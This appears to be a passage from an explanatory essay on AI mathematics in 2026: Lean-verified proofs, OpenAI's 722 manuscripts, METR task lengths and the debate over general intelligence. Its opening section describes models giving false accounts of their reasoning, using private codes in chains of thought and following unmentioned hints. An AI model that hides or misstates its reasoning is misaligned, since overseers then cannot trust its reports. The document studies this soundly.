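Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 came after the answer, so the account couldn't have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought can be false even when the answer depends on it. Suppose a model tracks a ball moving among five cups and writes each position as a colour: "red" for position 1, "blue" for position 2, and so on. Each pass uses the last colour to work out the next one, so deleting the colours would ruin the calculation. But someone who read the text literally would think the ball kept changing colour.

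Paraphrasing is a good test for a private code of this kind, because rewording the text would probably destroy the code. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview did just as well on maths problems when a paraphrase replaced its reasoning, which is good evidence that it wasn't relying on such a code for them. However, paraphrasing can't reveal anything that the original text left out.

Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can change a model's answer by changing its chain of thought, even if the chain of thought never mentions the hint. For example, if the hint is that a professor thinks the answer is A, the model might write only the arguments for A, and those arguments might then lead it to answer A.

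METR gives a made-up example in which the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, gets 16, later adds 7 and answers 23. The model may well need the written 16 to compute the final sum, and both calculations are correct, but it took the numbers from the clue and not from a dream.

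## What frontier systems have done

In 2026, AI systems began to solve mathematical problems whose answers nobody knew. A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written, so these results are better evidence of computation than exam scores are. But the systems combine many runs of a model with software and human decisions, so it is harder to tell what the results show about the model itself.

### From exam questions to open problems

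Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems with definite answers. When Epoch launched the hardest tier, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a corrected version. The corrections make the two scores hard to compare exactly, but they can't explain most of a gain that large.

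Astra did much worse on unsolved problems. Epoch also assembled 68 open questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Astra solved 2 of them in a run with a fixed budget. Each solution is stronger evidence than a right answer on Tier 4, if the problem really was open. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the mathematician who runs the website that lists the problems replied that "open" there means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in existing papers that he had missed.

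Eleven mathematicians designed a challenge called First Proof to prevent this. They chose ten problems from their own research that they had solved but not published, and encrypted the solutions until February 2026. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that publicly available models confidently produced proofs for all ten, but only two survived expert review. OpenAI thought an internal model, working alongside human experts, had probably solved at least six, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in one of those.

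AI systems then went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher within the year, according to the British mathematician Timothy Gowers, cited in Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Experts can take months to review a long proof, so AI companies often supply a version in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier results. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel applies exact rules, whereas a language model works with probabilities.

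The most famous result so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about the points where a certain function equals zero. If it is true, the prime numbers stray as little as possible from a formula for how common they are. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It has about 17 million lines of Lean code, far too many for a person to check. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

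1. The hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, is the real one. Experts had examined that statement carefully.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the one in Mathlib.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof. Two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

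On 25 November, a group at Anthropic used Claude to shorten the proof to about 76,000 lines. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that six checkers accepted the shorter version too. More than 99% of the original code was therefore unnecessary, so the original length is a poor measure of how much reasoning the proof needed.

A valid Lean proof may not support the claim a company makes about it. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team under Anders Hansen at Cambridge, found that the Lean code doesn't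 match the written paper. At one point, the written paper claims a stronger inequality than the one in the code.

Hansen still thinks the code contains a correct solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem has therefore passed a machine check, but the written argument has not. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not accepted the proof when OpenAI announced it. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published a stronger result in November. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported then that nobody outside their team had checked it.

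People can also disagree about which theorem needs proving, and a proof checker can't resolve that. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another prize problem, that the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists whom OpenAI had brought together confirmed that the Lean code matched the problem. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes this kind of existence proof.

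### 722 manuscripts at once

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant. If each group solves one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The true rate could be higher, because OpenAI may have left out minor results, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong.

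Most of the results came from one fixed procedure that used about as much computation per result as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* lists two exceptions, one of which is a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis that drew much of the attention. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who proved it would immediately win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Another manuscript gives a faster method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers. For very large n, it needs at most about n^2.25 steps, while the best previous method needed roughly n^2.37. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared this to breaking the long-jump record by a huge margin.

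About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts without Lean proofs, because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others. These counts are a minimum, because few people had read the manuscripts closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, some serious, among the proofs not checked in Lean.

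Specialists disagree about the quality of the work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven notable, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one of the manuscripts had a Lean proof. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. A badly written paper can still contain a true theorem, but bad writing makes errors harder to find when there is no Lean proof.

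### What a new theorem shows about the model

A model that is the first to prove a theorem can't have recalled the proof, but it could have recalled most of the ideas. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof, for example, builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban of Rutgers University developed in the 1980s, according to Mint. Edward Witten, who helped write the official description of the problem, believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Scientific American reports that OpenAI announced ten results in the summer, and that two of the most exciting used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Buckmaster and Alpöge also alleged that OpenAI had used their unpublished work on fluid equations, which the company denies.

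Human mathematicians use other people's ideas all the time, so relying on them doesn't make the results less of an achievement. But it does mean a new theorem isn't evidence of entirely new ideas. The model must have combined known ideas in a long argument that nobody had written down, which a store of remembered answers can't do.

A finished proof shows little about how a model found it. The most detailed studies of model internals concern short sums, and OpenAI released only shortened summaries of the model's reasoning, for 10 of the 372 groups. The amount of text does show that the work took more than one pass. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that run in a loop and can exchange messages) wrote roughly 130 billion tokens on the Navier–Stokes problem. That is an average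 of 13 million per agent, enough to fill a 256,000-token context window about 50 times. With a window of that size, the system would have had to carry intermediate results forward in summaries, messages or files, and the limits on a single transformer pass don't apply to such a system.

The number of failed attempts matters too. Suppose that one attempt at a problem succeeds with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If 10,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

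1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

A proof checker can then pick out the one correct proof. This shows that a system can produce a perfect proof even if the model behind it nearly always fails, although it isn't a model of what OpenAI's agents did, since they worked together. The approach works in mathematics, where proofs are easy to check, but in a field without a reliable check, nobody would know which of the 10,000 answers to believe. When OpenAI announced its ten results in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't reported how many other problems it had tried without success. OpenAI did give a total for the October manuscripts, but Sutherland wants it to publish the unsolved problems as well.

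People also made some of the important choices. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* reports that Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, some of which he says he doesn't fully understand. People had less influence on the proofs in the October manuscripts, and perhaps less on the choice of questions. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model may have generated them itself. OpenAI didn't respond when the magazine asked about this.

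These results show that the limit Lucas and Penrose argue for does little to restrict how useful a machine can be to mathematicians. They don't refute the argument, because every Lean proof is a proof within a formal system.

### Long tasks in software and research

Outside mathematics, METR has measured the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that models can complete. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person takes to do it, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR's 2026 estimate was at least 16 hours, with a wide margin of error.

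METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough longer tasks that the model fails. Mythos Preview had reached the upper end of METR's task collection, so its true 50% length could be much higher than 16 hours.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of a task, a model that succeeded on half of all 16-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of 5-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are rough.

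Research is harder to test, because part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. Jaeger and colleagues' argument about vague problems would predict roughly this outcome. But there were only two cases, and plenty of research by people gets rejected too.

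### Whether the tools count

Many of these systems write programs and run them. One view, close to that of Shojaee and colleagues in the dispute over Apple's puzzles, is that the tool, not the model, then does the computing.

However, we usually judge people together with the tools they use. An engineer who calculates the loads on a bridge with a computer still gets credit for designing the bridge. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer that checked nearly 2,000 cases, and mathematicians credit the proof to them. They had worked out which cases to check and why those cases were enough. Likewise, an agent that writes a program and runs it has done more than the processor that executes the program.

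The claim that no digital program could be generally intelligent applies equally to a language model alone and to one combined with a proof checker and a calculator, because the combined system is also a digital program. If general intelligence means doing most intellectual jobs as well as people do, we should judge the whole system, because an employer cares about the finished work.

A test in which the model uses a calculator is no evidence for claims about the model itself, such as that a transformer can multiply ten-digit numbers in a single pass or that a trained model can carry out thousands of steps without an error. The choice of tools also matters if intelligence means learning new skills quickly. An empty notebook seems fair, since a person can remember what she has tried, but a program that already contains the solution method does not. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra's score depended heavily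 on which software carried its reasoning from one move to the next.

Lean can check a proof but can't produce one. In OpenAI's account of the Navier–Stokes work, the agents found a proof in 88 hours, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. This suggests that the agents didn't need Lean to find the argument. However, the Lean code differs from the paper, so the translating model may have fixed mistakes or taken a different route with Lean's help.

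### Why researchers read the record differently

Yann LeCun said in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has argued for years that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that a machine needs an internal model that predicts the effects of its actions. Proving the new theorems takes no knowledge of how objects behave, so they aren't evidence against this argument. But the systems wrote enormous amounts of text and still produced correct proofs, which is evidence against his older argument that errors must compound as a model writes.

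In September, the American cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that Astra is generally intelligent. He has long argued that neural networks don't generalise reliably beyond their training examples, and that they should work together with programs that manipulate symbols by exact rules. The proofs are hard to reconcile with a strong version of his claim about generalisation, but they fit well with his case for combining the two, because Lean is a program of that kind.

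Others see the same record as progress towards general intelligence. thezvi argues that critics who said three years ago that language models couldn't do mathematics now have to find new reasons why the results don't count. This is a fair criticism of anyone who said that, but it doesn't address LeCun's main objection, which is about other abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the obvious warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. A test named in advance is more convincing than one chosen afterwards, but people may have chosen this problem because it was famous, not because solving it requires every kind of intelligence.

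Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the necessary skills don't extend far beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models would struggle to plan a wedding. It also reports that skilled forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the prize problems by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. These forecasts badly underestimated progress, which is a good reason to distrust confident predictions that models will fail elsewhere, though it isn't evidence that they will succeed.

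Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether skill at problems with easy, exact checks carries over to problems without them. In mathematics, a developer can reward a model for each valid proof and discard the invalid ones. Nobody can check a treatment plan or a business strategy in that way, and the results may take years to appear. There is still little evidence on such work. Most of METR's tasks have clear criteria for success, and the study by Kirgis and colleagues covered only two questions.
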